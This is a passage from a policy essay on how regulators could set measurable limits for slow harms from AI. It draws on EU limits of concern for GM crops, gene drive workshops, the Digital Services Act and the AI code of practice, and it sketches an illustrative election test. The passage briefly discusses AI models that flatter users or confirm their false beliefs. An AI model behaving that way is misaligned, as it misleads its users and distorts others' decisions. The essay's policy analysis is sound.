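EFSA introduced a related idea, the limit of concern, for genetically modified crops in 2010. *Limits of Concern* (Dolezel, Miklau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a threshold of acceptability for adverse effects, expressed in numbers or words. An effect beyond the threshold triggers regulatory concern even if no one has proved harm, either because it may indicate harm to something protected or because people consider the effect itself important.

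Dolezel and colleagues use the example of modified oilseed rape, which can cross with wild relatives, some of them threatened. A regulator could wait until a native population declines, as the EU largely does with invasive species, but by then the modified plants might be impossible to remove. The regulator could instead set the limit at an earlier step, such as the appearance of hybrids. They suggest that hybrids could be acceptable in ordinary farmland but unacceptable in a protected habitat, even if no native plant has been harmed yet.

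For maize that produces its own insecticide, they would go back a step further and limit exposure. Researchers know roughly how butterflies and moths respond to different amounts of its pollen, so a regulator can limit the pollen without first counting dead caterpillars.

An early limit is attractive for slow harms from AI. A health service worried about the skills of future doctors could limit the share of trainees who have never made a diagnosis without AI, instead of waiting ten years to see how they perform. But such a limit might forbid something harmless. The maize limit rests on a measured relationship between dose and harm, and nobody has measured an equivalent relationship for trainees. Until someone does, exceeding an early limit for AI should probably lead to a closer look rather than a ban.

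### Who named the values in the gene drive workshops?

In the examples so far, scientists and officials made all the choices. Four workshops in Ghana, Kenya, Botswana and Gabon between 2016 and 2018 involved a wider group at an earlier stage. The workshops were about gene drive mosquitoes, which researchers would engineer to pass a chosen gene to most of their offspring, so that it spreads through the wild population. The gene could reduce the number of mosquitoes or stop them carrying malaria.

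*Problem formulation for gene drive mosquitoes designed to reduce malaria transmission* (Teem, Ambali and colleagues, 2019) describes four workshops attended by participants who included scientists, ethicists, health professionals, regulators and policymakers. After presentations on the science, the participants split into 16 groups across the workshops, and each group considered a hypothetical mosquito. The organisers gave them a list of eight broad values, such as human health, biodiversity and water quality, and an "other" category for anything missing.

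Almost every group chose human health and biodiversity, while few or none chose air quality, soil or natural resources. Several used "other" to add social and economic concerns that a standard list of environmental values would have left out. For example, if malaria became rare, products that prevent or cure it might become harder to get.

The groups then worked out, step by step, how each harm might come about. In one pathway, the malaria mosquito declines, another insect takes its place, and a different disease spreads. If a group judged any necessary step unlikely, it treated the whole pathway as implausible.

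Teem and colleagues note that the groups had a single day for the exercise and that the results don't represent a consensus. The organisers had also invited people who already worked on biotechnology, malaria or science policy, so the participants were not a sample of the public. They named values and possible harms but set no limits on how much change would be acceptable. But they came from countries with malaria, where rejecting a useful mosquito could do as much harm as releasing a dangerous one.

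### Civic discourse in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess their effects on values much vaguer than colony size. The duty applies to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. Each year these services must look for systemic risks, including "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", and take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. The Act covers AI where such a service uses it, for example to rank posts or answer searches.

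In EFSA's terms, the Act sets only the legal goal. Legislators didn't say whose discourse they meant, which property of it mattered or how much decline would be too much, so each company has had to decide for itself.

The companies published their first reports in November 2024. They typically rated how severe and how likely each risk was, listed their countermeasures and judged how much risk remained. Most of the figures they can offer are about content that breaks their own rules, such as the number of posts removed. YouTube, for example, estimates its "violative view rate", the share of views that go to videos it later finds break its policies.

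Such a rate is a useful measure of exposure. It is better than the number of removals, which can rise because a platform has more bad content or has become better at finding it. But the rate doesn't measure civic discourse. A platform could remove every forbidden video and still leave voters knowing less about the parties because its algorithm ranks quarrels above policies.

A coalition of civil society groups made a similar complaint when it reviewed the reports in March 2025. It found that the companies had concentrated on what users post and had written too little about risks from platform design. It also found that they had given too little data to show whether their countermeasures worked.

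The lack of a limit also affects enforcement. In December 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over its handling of election risks, shortly after Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election. Because there is no agreed measure of harm to civic discourse, such a case has to focus on whether the company took adequate precautions.

There are reasonable arguments for leaving the value vague, since a precise rule can be easy to evade and an official target for the quality of public debate could tempt a government to police opinions. The danger of policing opinions is much smaller if the attribute is something like people's knowledge of the parties' published policies, which doesn't depend on holding approved views.

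### Harmful manipulation in the EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to calling for a limit. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and names four risks that developers must always assess: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. The code describes the last as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, when it affects large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

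For each of these four risks, developers must write acceptance criteria before deciding whether to go ahead with a model. They define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must also explain why the risk is acceptable below a given tier and allow a margin for error.

The magnitude in the criteria is therefore mainly that of the model's capability. This makes sense for weapons, where one success could be a catastrophe, but is less suitable for manipulation. A model that can shift opinions by 15 points in an experiment may do little harm if nobody uses it to shift opinions, while a weaker model that flatters hundreds of millions of users every day could distort many more beliefs. The word "strategic" may exclude this flattery, since nobody planned it.

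The developers also choose the tiers, and they disagree on whether manipulation needs one. In April 2025, before the code appeared, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks in its framework for severe risks and said it would handle the problem through other policies. In September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework, with a threshold for models that could substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. If regulators had set a common limit, users would not have to rely on each company's judgement.

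### Who should set the limit?

Developers know their models best and can change a limit in days, but they also profit from a lenient one. Pesticide companies have the same conflict of interest, and they supply most of the test data but don't decide what loss of bees is tolerable. The code of practice gives AI developers a larger role than pesticide companies have, though EU regulators can challenge how developers use that role.

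Regulators have legal authority and don't sell the product. Their main weakness is slowness. In the bee case, governments took eight years to choose a number and, more than five years later, still haven't brought it fully into use. An AI company might release a dozen models in that time. Governments also have a conflict of interest over civic discourse, because a party in power may benefit from voters' mistakes, so an independent election authority would be a better choice there than a minister.

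The public could take part directly. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI assistant. As in the gene drive workshops, the participants expressed values but did not set limits. People can choose a limit sensibly only if someone tells them what they would give up under each option and what it would allow. EFSA assigns that work to its scientists.

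The strongest case for letting users decide is that many of these harms happen to them. An adult who wants an assistant that always agrees may resent an assessor who counts that as harm. Users tended to approve of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as potentially disempowering, so limiting such conversations would remove some that users like. But a person who has come to believe something false will naturally approve of the assistant that confirmed it.

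Users' choices can also harm other people. PAN Europe objected that a beekeeper would have to accept the loss of up to 10% of his bees because another farmer sprayed. Similarly, someone who votes based on an assistant's false answer affects people who never used the assistant.

It seems reasonable to let users decide how much harm to accept when it falls mainly on themselves, provided they know about the risk and can easily change their minds. When the harm falls on others, an independent authority should choose the limit from published options after consulting the people affected. Many cases will be mixed. For example, a doctor may not mind losing a skill, but her patients may still need her to have it.

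### An illustrative goal for elections

If an election authority wanted to turn "civic discourse" into an enforceable goal for AI assistants, its scientists might take the earlier endpoint on accurate beliefs about the parties' policies and add a magnitude, a period and an area.

| Dimension | Illustrative goal |
|---|---|
| Entity | Adults who ask an AI assistant about a national election |
| Attribute | Share of factual statements about the parties' published policies that they judge correctly |
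| Magnitude | At most 2 percentage points lower than if they had used their other usual sources |
| Period | One month after they use the assistant, during the campaign |
| Area | Each EU member state separately |

To test it, researchers would randomly assign people to use either the assistant or their other sources. The separate results for each country matter because an assistant may answer well in French and badly in Estonian, and an EU-wide average would hide the difference.

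The scientists would also offer other magnitudes. The table below assumes a test of 20 statements and scores with a standard deviation of 20 points. The last column gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of showing that a harmless assistant stays within the limit, again using a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| Largest acceptable fall | What it would allow | People needed per country |
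|---|---|---|
| 5 points | One extra mistake per person | About 400 |
| 2 points | Two extra mistakes for every five people | About 2,500 |
| 1 point | One extra mistake for every five people | About 9,900 |

Testing the 2-point limit in all 27 member states would take about 67,000 people, fewer than took part in the British persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The authority would have to decide whether a stricter 1-point limit is worth recruiting four times as many participants. It would also have to say in advance what happens when an assistant fails. For example, it could require the developer to direct election questions to official sources until a new version passes.

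An average fall of 2 points could still mean that one user in ten had lost 20 points and the rest had lost nothing. The authority might therefore set another limit for groups likely to be more susceptible, such as first-time voters, and recruit enough of them to test it.
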